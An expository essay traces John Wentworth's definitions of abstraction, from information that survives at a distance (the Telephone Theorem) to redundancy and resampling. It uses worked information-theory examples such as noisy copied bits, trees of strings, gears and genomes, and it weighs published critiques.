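# From information at a distance to redundancy-based definitions of abstraction

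## The question and the concepts needed to follow it

An abstraction is a short description that stands in for a much longer one. The usual example is a box of gas. A litre of air at room temperature and pressure holds about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. Even if every molecule is treated as a point, a full description of one instant takes three numbers for each position and three for each velocity, or about 1.5 × 10²³ in all. But an engineer can calculate the pressure on the walls from just the temperature, the volume and the number of molecules, using the ideal gas law (PV = nRT). The same few numbers are enough for nearly any prediction about the gas an hour from now, or about how much it will warm the room around it.

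An account of abstraction has to explain why numbers such as temperature and volume are useful summaries of a gas's microscopic state, while the speed of the fastest molecule, also a short summary, is almost useless. It has to do so without assuming beforehand that somebody will ask about temperature. John Wentworth (2020), in *Public Static*, began with roughly the idea that temperature and volume are useful because they settle the questions people ask about gases, but found this too permissive. A street map of New York leaves out the potholes and building facades, and people can still use it to answer questions about routes reliably. But if the right questions are whichever ones can be answered from the map, then anything counts as a good map of anything else.

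Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment, has given two such accounts, the later one with David Lorell. In the first, the right summary of one part of a system is the information about it that remains relevant to distant parts after the noise in between has wiped out the rest. The second does not mention distance. If the gas is divided into large chunks, any single chunk is enough to work out the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one chunk give almost no further information about the molecules in another. Both accounts fit the gas, but it is less obvious whether they are the same idea and what Wentworth and Lorell gained or gave up in moving from the first to the second.

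A larger conjecture, the natural abstraction hypothesis, lies behind both. The hypothesis is that for most physical systems, the information relevant far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system, and that many different kinds of mind converge on roughly the same summaries. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) added a third claim, that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. In a May 2022 interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he gave the example of the water bottle beside him, whose position can be described with about six numbers although it contains roughly a mole of particles. If the hypothesis is true, researchers should be able to find recognisable concepts inside neural networks, which is much of its appeal to AI alignment researchers.

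In his slides *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth briefly argues that small summaries must be common because science could not work the way it does without them. This is suggestive, but science has done best where small summaries exist, so its record is a biased sample. A proper test needs a definition of "summary" that someone could apply to a system nobody has studied yet.

### Information, independence and error

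Wentworth states his definitions in terms of probability. No observer knows where the molecules are, so a probability distribution over their possible states represents what the observer knows. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, a plain-language guide to the work, interprets this as a claim that Bayesian calculations are a good model of what capable minds do, however those minds work internally. The definitions do not assume that brains or neural networks literally carry out such calculations.

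One small example illustrates most of the tools. Somebody flips a fair coin, and the result is X. A clerk writes down the result as Y, making an error one time in ten. A second clerk, who never saw the coin, copies Y as Z and also makes an error one time in ten. The coin and the faulty record come from *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (Wentworth, 2022); the second clerk and the figures in bits below are added here for illustration.

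The *entropy* of a variable is the average uncertainty about its value, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

Entropy is 1 bit for the fair coin and 0 bits for a coin with heads on both sides. *Conditional entropy*, H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. Here that is the uncertainty about whether the clerk made a mistake, which is 0.469 bits for a one-in-ten chance of error.

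*Mutual information* is the amount by which knowledge of one variable reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

The mutual information between the coin and the first record is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, so a clerk who is right nine times out of ten loses nearly half the information. Mutual information is the same in both directions and is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

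The coin and the second copy are not independent, since they agree 82% of the time. But once someone has seen the first record, seeing the coin as well would not help them guess what the second clerk wrote, because the second clerk worked only from the record. This is called *conditional independence*. X and Z are independent given Y when P(x, z | y) = P(x | y) P(z | y). In a *Markov chain*, written X → Y → Z, each variable depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. The independence also holds with the chain reversed, so the arrows need not show the direction of cause.

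The *data processing inequality*, I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), holds for Markov chains. The second clerk cannot restore information about the coin that the first record lacks. With these error rates, the second copy has 0.320 bits of information about the coin, and the tenth copy in such a line has about 0.008. But the inequality only rules out an increase, and clerks who never make a mistake pass on the full bit however long the chain is. Wentworth's Telephone Theorem, the central result of his first account, describes which information survives a long chain.

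Most systems are networks, with many routes from one part to another. In a network, the counterpart of the middle clerk is a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that, once known, makes everything on one side of it independent of everything on the other. *The Telephone Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) gives the example of a physical box that someone closes and later opens. The contents can affect the outside world only through the walls, or through their state at the moments of closing and opening, so the walls and those two moments together form a blanket. For a sealed box of gas left alone, the complete microscopic state at noon is a blanket between the morning and the afternoon.

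Blankets also give "far away" a meaning. Two parts of a system are far apart when a long sequence of nested blankets lies between them, whatever the physical distance. On AXRP, Wentworth agreed with the interviewer that the layers could be tightly or loosely packed, and said the construction was about defining what far away means and "not really about the distance itself".

So far every statement of independence has been exact, and real systems seldom oblige. Two chunks of gas are very nearly independent given the temperature, and a definition that demanded perfection would exclude the very case it is meant to cover. The tool for "nearly" is the *KL divergence*, which compares a true distribution P with a substitute Q:

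D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

The Kullback-Leibler divergence of P from Q is the average number of extra bits needed to encode data from P with a code designed for Q. It is zero when the two distributions match.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, use divergence to measure the error of claims about structure. Any claim of independence is equivalent to a *factorization*, a way of writing the joint distribution as a product of simpler pieces. For example, if the coin and the first record are independent, then P(x, y) = P(x) P(y). The error of this claim is the divergence between the left side and the right side, which here equals the mutual information, 0.531 bits. The claim that the coin and the second copy are independent given the first record has an error of zero.

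The conditional entropy H(Y|X) measures the error in another kind of claim, that Y is a function of X. For example, the claim that the coin fully determines the first record has an error of 0.469 bits. Because both kinds of error are measured in bits, a proof that combines several approximate premises can add their errors to bound the error in the conclusion.

Wentworth and Lorell write such claims as diagrams of arrows, and *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* explains the convention. The distribution is given first, and a diagram is a statement about it that may be true, false, or true to within some error ε. Statisticians, by contrast, usually draw a diagram to define a distribution. A true diagram may have more arrows than it needs; for example, mutually independent variables satisfy every diagram over them.

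The last concept is the *latent variable*, or latent, which is a variable that nobody observes directly. For example, someone who rolls a die a thousand times sees the rolls but not the die's bias. The guide *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* counts even an ordinary ball as a latent, because a person senses only patches of light and pressure on the skin and infers the ball from them.

In the forum post *Natural Latents: The Math* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell define the term precisely. Let X be all the observed variables. A latent Λ is defined by P(Λ | X), the probability of each value of Λ given each possible set of observations. For the bias of the die, this is the distribution of plausible biases given the rolls. For the average energy of a gas, there is no uncertainty, because the positions and velocities determine it.

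This definition is very permissive. The bias of the die together with the flip of an unrelated coin is also a latent, and so is an exact copy of one chunk of the gas. Being a latent therefore barely distinguishes temperature from other variables, and only further conditions on Λ can select among latents. The definition also allows the kind of disagreement the natural abstraction hypothesis is about, since two observers can make identical predictions about X and still explain them with quite different latents.

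### The definitions in order, 2020 to 2025

Wentworth developed these ideas in public, mostly in posts on the forum LessWrong. *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* belongs to his series *Abstraction 2020* and was online by 16 April 2020, when another post linked to it. He wrote there that abstraction in practice means keeping the information relevant to things far away and throwing out everything else. *Public Static*, a more settled write-up, followed in June and extended the idea from a single variable to a system of variables.

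*The Telephone Theorem* appeared on 31 August 2021 and, by Wentworth's own account, was his main foundation for about a year and a half. *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, published on 13 February 2022, introduced resampling, which replaces the value of one variable with a new one drawn from its distribution given all the others, and repeats this many times with different variables. Wentworth argued that the information about the starting state that remains after resampling is the same information that remains at a distance. He wrote that he first noticed that the Telephone Theorem needs information to be redundant, and only later found the intuition for this idea.

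Wentworth published *The Lightcone Theorem* on 15 May 2023. In it he complained that his earlier results described what happens in infinite limits, and that the obvious repair, adding error terms to the old arguments, gave only weak conclusions. The new theorem established exact independence at a finite distance. *Natural Latents: The Math*, online by 29 December 2023, introduced the second account, in which a latent must make the chunks independent and also be recoverable from them. Its opening paragraph identifies the handling of approximation as a major piece that had been missing. The paper *Natural Latents*, dated 5 September 2025, uses the same conditions for a new purpose, to guarantee that one observer can translate a concept into another observer's terms.

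### What to judge a new definition by

A new definition can improve on the old one, change the subject, or do a bit of both, and the simplest check is whether it selects the same variables. These vary even for a gas. *The Telephone Theorem* lists the surviving quantities as energy, molecule count and volume, "or temperature, density and pressure, which are equivalent". For an ideal gas the two sets are not strictly equivalent. Density and temperature together fix the pressure, so the second set holds only two independent numbers where the first holds three, and one litre of air has the same temperature, density and pressure as ten litres of the same air. The 2023 post gives pressure and temperature as the summary that two chunks share, and the 2025 paper gives temperature alone, for a gas in a fixed container. These differences are partly due to what each set-up holds fixed, but a snapshot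 of the whole gas also contains the size of the box, which a small chunk does not.

Definitions of abstraction can also be judged by what they allow one to prove, and under what assumptions. Wentworth suggested this test on AXRP while discussing modularity, a different concept. A wrong definition includes cases that do not belong and excludes cases that do, and its theorems need overly restrictive assumptions to reach rather weak conclusions. For abstraction, applying the test means checking what a theorem assumes and whether it covers a real box of gas, with finitely many molecules and some stated error, or only an infinite one. The Telephone Theorem assumes a sequence of nested blankets. The 2025 theorems instead assume two observers who already agree on how to divide the world into chunks, and it is not obvious that this is a weaker assumption.

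Wentworth wrote in 2022 that when different intuitive definitions turn out to be basically equivalent, that is "strong evidence that we're on the right track". The inference is reasonable, but it depends on the equivalence holding, and his proofs at that point were sketches that he expected to contain subtle errors.

Explanation is harder to score. Someone who types "4+3" into a computer can ignore the exact voltages in the processor. According to the 2020 account, this is because noise in the chip wipes out the fine detail within a few microns, and only the numbers reach the screen. A pair of conditions on a latent variable could pick out the same numbers without explaining why only they reach the screen.

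## The first view: an abstraction is the information that reaches far-away parts

Someone planning a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles can plan the Los Angeles end without knowing which streets they will take out of San Francisco. They need only the highway for the middle of the trip and a rough arrival time. Wentworth's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* uses this example and another, in which an astronomer predicting the Sun's path can treat the other stars as points. At that distance, the arrangement of matter inside a star affects the Sun's path only through the star's total mass and centre of mass. The omitted details matter close by, but almost nothing far away depends on them.

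### The 2020 definition

Let X be one part of a system, and let Z be the parts close to it, through which X interacts with everything else. A function f(X) is an adequate summary of X if

P[Y | X] = P[Y | f(X)]

for every Y that overlaps neither X nor Z. Somebody who knows only f(X) can then predict anything far away as well as somebody who knows X completely.

The definition averages over the nearby parts instead of fixing their values. This choice matters because relevance can depend on circumstances. For example, if a program returns one of two stored numbers depending on a third, each of the two matters only some of the time. Wentworth chose averaging because it fits the examples. A person asking how one voltage in a processor affects the answer to "4+3" is willing to average over the likely voltages in the neighbouring wires.

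X is always an adequate summary of itself, so the useful object is the smallest adequate summary. This is the function that takes each value of X to the predictions it supports:

f*(x) = P[Y | X = x]

Two values of X count as the same when they lead to the same predictions about Y. No adequate summary can be coarser than this grouping, because merging two values with different predictions would make at least one of the predictions wrong.

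As an example that is not Wentworth's, suppose X is the roll of a die. A distant lamp lights with probability 0.9 after an even roll and 0.1 after an odd roll. The six possible rolls lead to only two different predictions about the lamp, so the smallest summary is whether the roll was even. Now add a second distant lamp, which lights with probability 0.9 after a roll above three and 0.1 otherwise. The smallest summary that works for both lamps has four values: "1 or 3", "2", "5" and "4 or 6". The definition requires a single summary that works for every distant Y, so a new lamp can add distinctions to the summary but never remove them.

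Wentworth also applied the definition to many parts at once. If the chunks X₁, …, Xₖ are all far apart and each has an adequate summary, then the chunks are independent of one another given the summaries:

P[X₁, …, Xₖ | f₁(X₁), …, fₖ(Xₖ)] = P[X₁ | f₁(X₁)] × … × P[Xₖ | fₖ(Xₖ)]

With two chunks, X₁ is related to X₂ only through the summary f₁(X₁), so once the summary is known, the rest of X₁ adds no information about X₂. Wentworth found this version the most useful starting point for his own work, and it already resembles the later view.

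A planner needs more than predictions, so the 2020 post also has a causal version. It requires that setting X to any value with a given summary has the same effect far away. For example, if the driver has to reach the highway by noon, any route that does so will work. This requirement is too strict for some systems. A fluid model that tracks only the density in each small cell of space will fail if somebody pushes all the molecules in a cell into one corner. For such cases, Wentworth suggested requiring only that the effect be the same when the intervention picks a typical microscopic state with the given summary.

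### A test on random networks

Finding the smallest summary requires working out which values of X lead to the same predictions. In a general network this problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. Wentworth therefore started with networks of Gaussian variables in which each variable is a weighted sum of others plus noise. Standard matrix operations are enough to solve the problem in these networks.

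In his first quick check, in April 2020, he used 1,000 such variables with random connections and observed 100 of them. With weak connections, the observed variables were almost independent. With stronger connections, a single shared factor accounted for about 98.9% of the correlation among them, and the change from one pattern to the other was abrupt. But the variables had no positions, so this check provided little evidence about distance.

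A year later he built a network of 50,000 variables scattered over a plane and joined to their neighbours in a mesh of triangles. The weights were random, with a variance of ⅔. He then picked three well-separated neighbourhoods of about 110 variables each and asked how much of the first was relevant to the second and to the third.

For Gaussian variables, the answer lies in the table of covariances between the two neighbourhoods. A singular value decomposition splits this table into separate channels. Each channel pairs one weighted sum of variables in the first neighbourhood with one in the other, and its singular value measures how strongly the two sums vary together. The slides for a later talk, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, list the first five values for the first pair of neighbourhoods. The six largest for both pairs were:

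| Channel | Neighbourhoods 1 and 2 | Neighbourhoods 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 599,000 | 750,000,000,000 |
| 2 | 122 | 58,800,000,000 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 251,000,000 |
| 4 | 0.0010 | 2,240 |
| 5 | 0.0002 | 14.6 |
| 6 | 0.00001 | 2.5 |

Wentworth distrusted any value smaller than about a hundred-millionth of the largest, because rounding errors could produce it. That leaves three channels for each pair. A more generous count gives at most seven for the first pair and eight for the second.

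He also compared the weighted sums. The first two sums in neighbourhood 1 were nearly the same whether the distant partner was neighbourhood 2 or neighbourhood 3, with correlations of about 0.996, but the agreement weakened from the third sum on. This is the more interesting result, because the definition requires one summary that serves every distant part, and the summaries for these two parts were mostly the same.

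In any network, the variables on the edge of a neighbourhood form a Markov blanket, so they adequately summarise the whole neighbourhood. The test might simply have rediscovered these variables. To rule this out, Wentworth enlarged a neighbourhood step by step. The number of edge variables grew while the number of channels stayed flat.

The set-up was favourable in some respects. When he replaced the mesh with a network of random links, in which few variables are far apart, the summaries grew to 10 or 12 numbers and agreed only sometimes. He also chose weights at the boundary between those so small that noise wipes out everything over a distance and those so large that a single factor dominates the whole network, because he thought the definition was most likely to fail there. Covariances also depend on how widely each variable ranges, so a small singular value need not mean little information.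 Rescaling each neighbourhood first would leave the number of nonzero channels unchanged, but the figure of three depends on a cut-off, which might then fall elsewhere.

Linear networks also leave out chaos, the tendency of tiny differences to grow until they dominate. Wentworth thought chaos was central to how real systems lose detail, and he had hoped to handle it by treating a chaotic system as linear within each small region. When this failed, he went back to theory. The trajectory of a chaotic system leaves the small region, travels a long way and returns close to where it began, and a linear approximation within the region can't capture the detail lost along the way.

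### The Telephone Theorem

In the children's game of Telephone, each player whispers a message to the next, and it usually comes out at the far end as nonsense. Wentworth's theorem treats any sequence of nested Markov blankets as a game of this kind. Let M₀ be the original message and M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on the successive blankets. Each blanket screens off everything inside it, so the sequence is a Markov chain:

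M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → M₃ → …

For example, M₀ could be the temperature of a toaster, and the blankets could be successive layers of air between it and a thermometer across the room. Small, unpredictable air currents destroy information about the toaster's temperature. The air also gets cooler with distance, but a predictable drop loses no information, because whoever reads the thermometer can correct for it.

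The first step of the proof is to show that the amount of information, I(M₀;Mₙ), approaches a limit. By the data processing inequality, it never rises from one blanket to the next, and it can't fall below zero. If it starts out finite, the losses must therefore shrink toward zero. For example, a 10-bit message can lose a tenth of a bit or more at most 100 times, however long the chain.

The second step asks what a blanket must be like if it loses nothing at all. Leon Lang answered this exactly, for variables with finitely many values, in *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*. According to his version, the following two statements are equivalent for any n ≥ 1:

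- I(M₀;Mₙ) = I(M₀;Mₙ₊₁).
- There are functions f and g such that f(Mₙ) = g(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1, and these carry everything the two blankets reveal about the origin: P(M₀ | Mₙ) = P(M₀ | f(Mₙ)) and P(M₀ | Mₙ₊₁) = P(M₀ | g(Mₙ₊₁)).

The equation f(Mₙ) = g(Mₙ₊₁) is the deterministic constraint. In the game, the constraint might be that every player passes on a message as long as the one they heard, however badly they garble the words.

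To prove that the first statement implies the second, start from an identity that holds for every Markov chain:

I(M₀;Mₙ) − I(M₀;Mₙ₊₁) = I(M₀;Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁)

The left side is the information lost in one step. The right side is what Mₙ could still add about the origin for someone who already knows Mₙ₊₁. If the loss is zero, the earlier blanket adds nothing to the later one. The later blanket adds nothing to the earlier one either, because the sequence is a Markov chain. The joint distribution therefore factorizes in two ways:

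P(M₀ | Mₙ) P(Mₙ, Mₙ₊₁) = P(M₀ | Mₙ₊₁) P(Mₙ, Mₙ₊₁)

Cancelling the common factor leaves P(M₀ | Mₙ) = P(M₀ | Mₙ₊₁) for every pair of values that can occur together. Let f map each value of Mₙ to the conditional distribution of M₀ given that value, and let g do the same for Mₙ₊₁. The two distributions always agree, so f(Mₙ) = g(Mₙ₊₁), and each contains all the information its blanket has about M₀. Conversely, if f(Mₙ) = g(Mₙ₊₁) and this shared value contains all the information each blanket has about M₀, then both blankets give the same conditional distribution of M₀ and so have the same information about it.

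A real chain may never reach a step with exactly zero loss. Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, supplied the argument for this case. They showed that the forecasts P(M₀ | Mₙ) converge in probability, meaning that large differences between late forecasts become arbitrarily unlikely. Their proof relies on the fact that the loss between two blankets is itself a KL divergence:

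I(M₀;Mₙ) − I(M₀;Mₙ₊₁) = average of D( P(M₀ | Mₙ) ‖ P(M₀ | Mₙ₊₁) )

So the bits lost in a step measure how much the two forecasts disagree. If a step loses 0.01 bits, Pinsker's inequality implies that, on average, the forecasts differ by at most about six percentage points on any event. This bound holds at every finite step, though the theorem is about the limit.

Probabilists already knew the limit in another form. *On the Tail Events of a Markov Chain*, an older paper, studies events that depend only on the indefinitely late part of a chain, and describes them through a convergent sequence of random variables. It does this mainly by running the chain backwards and applying the martingale convergence theorem, which applies to sequences of updated averages. The forecasts in the Telephone Theorem form such a sequence in reverse, since each blanket's forecast is the average of the possible forecasts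 from the blanket before it. Wentworth added the proposal that this limit explains abstraction.

An obvious objection to the theorem is that it is nearly a tautology. A blanket's best forecast of the origin trivially contains whatever the blanket reveals about the origin, and a quantity that cannot go below zero cannot keep falling by the same amount. The appendix to the 2023 critique, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, reduces the theorem to the claim that P(M₀ | Mₙ) and P(M₀ | Mₙ₊₁) agree in the limit. It also warns that writing fₙ in place of the forecast suggests a function that is small or interpretable, as temperature is, though the theorem guarantees neither.

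Wentworth was excited mainly because the result might make long-range probability distributions easier to compute. Computing one directly requires summing over everything in between, whereas a constraint between neighbouring blankets is an equation that one could hope to solve locally. This is a useful hint about where to look, since physicists do find conserved quantities such as energy by studying how one moment leads to the next, without simulating a gas over a long period. But the proof doesn't show how to find such constraints. The only one it constructs is the forecast itself, which is what the constraint was supposed to make easier to compute.

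### A noisy bit and a tree of strings

Suppose the message is one fair bit and each player copies it with a 1% chance of error. After n copies, the chance that the copy differs from the original is

eₙ = (1 − 0.98ⁿ) / 2

and the information that remains is 1 bit minus the entropy of an error with that probability. The first copy keeps 0.92 bits, the tenth 0.56 and the hundredth 0.013. By the thousandth, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits remain.

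Someone who sees the first copy gives the original bit a 99% chance of matching it; for the second copy, the chance is 98.02%. Because the error rate changes at every step, two successive forecasts are never equal, so the constraint holds with probability zero at every finite step. But both forecasts approach 50%, so they become equal in the limit, where they give no information about the original bit.

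In Wentworth's own, more surprising example, someone cuts two new strings to match the length of an original, then throws the original away. They do the same with each new string, round after round. Each cut adds an independent random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The 2ⁿ strings left after n rounds form the nth blanket.

Any single string is a poor record. It has passed through n cuts, each with its own error, so its total error has variance nσ², which grows without limit. The average of the whole layer does much better. The kth round adds 2ᵏ independent errors, and averaging them adds only σ²/2ᵏ to the variance. The total is

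σ²/2 + σ²/4 + … + σ²/2ⁿ = σ²(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)

This never exceeds σ². After any number of rounds, the layer as a whole is as informative as one direct measurement of the original string with an error of about σ. The average contains all the layer's information about the original length, because the errors are Gaussian and every string has the same position in the tree.

Converting these results to bits requires specifying how uncertain the original length was. The table below assumes that the length has a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 10σ. The assumption and the figures are not Wentworth's.

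| Rounds of copying | Noisy bit | One string | Whole layer of strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 bits | 3.33 bits | 3.83 bits |
| 10 | 0.56 | 1.73 | 3.33 |
| 100 | 0.013 | 0.50 | 3.33 |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.07 | 3.33 |

The last column levels off although no string ever matches its parent exactly. The constraint that carries the information is the equality of successive layer averages, which is also false at every finite step, but the gap between the averages shrinks towards zero. Wentworth discussed this loophole at length when he introduced the theorem, but left it out of a later progress update. As *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions* points out, he instead described the result there as "All information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost in the long run". The tree is a counterexample to the most natural reading of that sentence, since it loses some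 information about the original string in the early rounds, keeps the rest indefinitely and never conserves anything perfectly in a single round.

Survival in the tree depends on an enormous number of redundant copies, about 10³⁰ strings after 100 rounds. If each string produced only one successor, every layer would have the same number of strings, K, and the variance of the average after n rounds would be nσ²/K, which grows without limit. With 1,000 strings per layer, the average after 100,000 rounds would be as unreliable as a single string after 100. A fixed amount of redundancy delays the loss, possibly for a very long time, but does not prevent it. An exactly conserved quantity, such as the energy of a sealed gas, does not need this redundancy.

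Wentworth suspected that every constraint that becomes exact only in the limit works by averaging out independent errors. Mathematically, this is false. Suppose the players in the noisy bit example become more careful, with error rates of 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, halving each time. About 0.86 bits then survive forever, although every player can make a mistake and there is only one copy at any moment. Wentworth's guess could still be right about physical systems, where error rates may rarely shrink like this. In any case, he later built on a different part of the example, the copying of information into many places, in *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, where resampling replaces the long chain.

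### What destroys the detail

The best argument for this view is that it connects abstraction to a physical process. Interactions are local, so information that travels far passes through many intermediate layers. Most layers add noise, and chaos magnifies it. People ignore the thermal motion of individual atoms in a gear because that motion soon stops making any predictable difference elsewhere. People's interests and memory limits have little to do with it. Similarly, a mouse running from a cat has no use for the movement of each hair on the cat. On this view, different minds converge on similar concepts because the same information reaches all of them.

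The definition also doesn't mention anybody's purposes. Wentworth compares information at a distance to the conservation of energy. Somebody has to write down the equation, but energy is conserved even in places nobody has seen.

The comparison holds less well for the probabilities. If the molecules in a perfectly isolated box followed exact, reversible laws, their complete state at noon would determine their complete state at midnight, and vice versa. No snapshot would lose anything, and the surviving summary would be the position and velocity of every molecule. The Telephone Theorem still applies to such a chain, as *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions* notes, because it only describes whatever survives. Wentworth's gas loses detail because he assumes quantum uncertainty, which chaotic collisions amplify. Limited knowledge of the starting state combined with limited precision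 in later measurements would have a similar effect, but the effect would then depend on how precisely some observer can measure. The evidence that detail is destroyed comes from physics rather than from the theorem.

Starlight seems to contradict the claim that many layers destroy detail, because it appears to reach the eye in one hop across many light years. Wentworth answers that the light passes through many layers, but nearly empty space disturbs it very little at each one. This answer is consistent, but it implies that a lot of detail can survive a long trip when the path is clear. Everything a person sees across a valley has reached a distant part of the system, yet most of it isn't part of their concepts. So information at a distance is at best an upper limit on what they will use.

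Another doubt is that information sometimes seems to vanish and come back. A player who mishears can ask for the message again, and someone can forget an idea and recover it years later from a notebook. Information lost along a Markov chain cannot return, so the blanket must include whatever makes the recovery possible. The blanket at the moment of mishearing must include the first speaker's memory, and the blanket after the idea is forgotten must include the notebook. The theorem still holds, but blankets in a world with memory and writing are much larger and less tidy than those in a line of whispering players.

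### Far from what, and how far

The definition and the theorem also differ in what they summarize. The 2020 definition summarizes X, the nearby thing, keeping the information relevant to any distant Y. The theorem concerns what increasingly distant blankets reveal about one fixed target, the origin M₀, and its functions fₙ summarize those blankets. In the toaster example, the definition covers the facts about the toaster that are relevant to the distant air and everything else far away, while the theorem covers what a distant layer of air reveals about the toaster.

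For a single chain, we can also work backwards from the limit to a summary of the origin, by grouping the values of M₀ according to what they imply about the limit. The exact definition has a weakness here, because at any finite distance it keeps every distinction that has any effect. After 1,000 noisy copies, an original 0 and an original 1 still lead to very slightly different predictions, so the smallest summary that satisfies P[Y | X] = P[Y | f(X)] is the entire bit, kept to preserve only 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits of information. To discard anything in a case like this, the definition needs a tolerance for error, which the 2020 version lacks.

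With several chains, different blankets can also give different abstractions, as Jenner and colleagues objected. In a simple example added here, a device in the middle of a long cable holds two bits. It sends the first bit only to the left and the second only to the right, both without error. Blankets that advance to the left preserve only the first bit, and blankets that advance to the right preserve only the second. Neither bit alone is the abstraction of the device, and getting both requires blankets in both directions. The theorem does not guarantee that the summaries from different directions will agree, or that together they will be much smaller than the original. Wentworth's network test is better evidence on agreement because he changed the distant partner, but he compared only two partners.

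The last objection is that the theory takes distance to infinity, while most useful abstractions matter at moderate distances. Jenner and colleagues give the example of a gear. Its rotation speed is relevant to someone standing a few feet away. In another galaxy it is irrelevant, because noise has long since erased it, and by the heat death of the universe hardly any present fact about the gear will make a difference. If "far" means infinitely far, the theory discards the gear's speed along with the jiggling of its atoms. Jenner and colleagues would rather know whether there are distinct scales of abstraction or whether detail fades smoothly with distance. Wentworth agreed with the objection and replied that finite approximations had been a major focus of his for the previous couple of months.

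Part of the argument still holds for finite systems. A chain of N steps that starts with H bits must contain at least one step that loses at most H/N bits, and the forecasts on either side of that step nearly agree. *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions* sketches a related result, based on an idea of Wentworth's, that doesn't need a chain. Take n variables that carry information about some target Y, and remove them one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal loses the most information about Y. The total loss cannot exceed the entropy of Y, so for any ε greater than H(Y)/n, some removal must lose less than ε. At that point, removing any single remaining variable would lose almost no information. The appendix calls this a plateau and hypothesizes that interesting abstractions are found at such plateaus. The counting argument shows that plateaus exist when there are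 enough variables, but it doesn't show that a particular abstraction, such as the rotation of a gear, is found at one.

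## The transitional view: an abstraction is what survives resampling

Every patch of metal in a spinning gear turns at the same rate. Someone who lost all the data about one patch could still work out its average motion from the rest of the gear, but not the motions of its individual atoms. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth uses this difference to define abstraction. He imagines erasing one part of a system, filling the gap with a random guess that fits everything else, and repeating this with other parts for a long time. The abstract information is whatever information about the original state remains.

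### Why information that travels far is redundant

The idea came from *The Telephone Theorem*, which states that information crosses an endless sequence of Markov blankets only if deterministic constraints carry it from each blanket to the next. If those constraints hold exactly, anyone who knows a single blanket can calculate the quantity they carry. A thousand blankets that don't overlap therefore contain a thousand separate records of that quantity.

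Resampling erases one variable and draws a new value from its distribution given all the others. The variable belongs to at most one layer, so the other layers still determine the quantity. The draw cannot produce a value inconsistent with them, because that would violate an equation that holds with probability 1. The quantity therefore survives this step and, by the same argument, each later one.

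Jenner and colleagues sketched a version for constraints that become exact only in the limit, like the average length of the strings in each generation of copies. Redrawing one variable changes at most one layer, which doesn't affect the limit because the limit depends only on what happens arbitrarily far out.

Redundancy also covers cases in which distance is hard to define. It would be hard to say how many Markov blankets lie between two pencils, for example, but someone can learn from any pencil that pencils have a graphite core and apply this to the others. If one pencil were lost, they could easily guess what it was made of by looking at the rest.

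Information that travels far survives resampling, but the converse need not hold. *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions* gives the extreme case of a system in which every variable appears exactly twice. If one copy is erased, it can be restored from the other, so the whole system survives resampling however random it is. The natural fix is to erase several variables at once, so that both copies are sometimes lost. Wentworth accepted this fix, but it raises the question of how many variables to erase, and a rule designed for pairs would fail on tightly linked groups of three or four.

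### The procedure

Wentworth's 2022 procedure has four steps:

1. Take variables X₁, …, Xₙ with a joint distribution P, and a starting state X⁰ drawn from P.
2. Pick one variable at random, discard its value, and draw a new one from P(Xᵢ | all the other current values).
3. Repeat this many times. Call the state after t draws Xᵗ.
4. Find out what Xᵗ still reveals about X⁰ when t is very large.

The amount of redundant information is the mutual information between the starting state and the long-run state, I(X⁰; X∞). Statisticians call the resampling procedure *Gibbs sampling* and routinely use it to draw samples from complicated distributions. They usually want the samples to become independent of the starting state quickly, but Wentworth is interested in the information about that state that is lost slowly. Each draw leaves the overall distribution unchanged, so Xᵗ is always as typical a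 state as X⁰, and only the relationship between the two can change.

One of his examples is a large collection of human genomes. Someone throws one away and draws a replacement based on the others. At most positions the others all have the same base, so the replacement has it too. If 10% of the others have a certain mutation, the replacement has about a 10% chance of having it. After many rounds the original genomes are gone, but the common sequence and the approximate frequency of each mutation remain.

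This example works only because the person drawing the genomes does not know the frequencies beforehand. If they did, one person's genome would not help predict an unrelated person's, and nothing would be redundant. Wentworth gave a similar answer to a reader who asked whether blobs of random noise would count as an abstraction. He said that if the blobs share an unknown average or spread, that is the abstract information, and that completely independent blobs have none.

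For the gear, Wentworth suggested patches of about a hundred atoms, each giving a reasonably precise estimate of the rotation speed. A rough calculation, added here, suggests that such patches are too small. At room temperature, an iron atom's thermal speed in any one direction is about 210 metres per second, and averaging over 100 atoms reduces this to about 21. The rim of a gear ten centimetres across, turning 1,000 times a minute, moves at only about 5 metres per second. A snapshot of one patch is therefore nearly useless, but a million patches together give the rim's speed to within about 0.02 metres per second. The example still works, because resampling a patch only requires the rest of the gear to determine the speed. Requiring every patch to be enough by itself is a stronger condition, which matters in the later view.

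### A coin and its written record

The smallest example has two variables, a fair coin and a written record that always correctly states how it landed. Suppose the record reads "H". If we resample the coin given the record, we get heads again. If we then resample the record given the coin, we get "H" again. The bit survives forever because each variable stores it while the other is resampled.

If the record has a 10% chance of error, so does each redraw. The coin and the record take turns copying each other, so information is lost exactly as it was in the line of fallible clerks described earlier. After 100 rounds of two draws each, the record has only about 10⁻³⁹ bits of information about the original record. With two variables, only the information in deterministic constraints lasts indefinitely.

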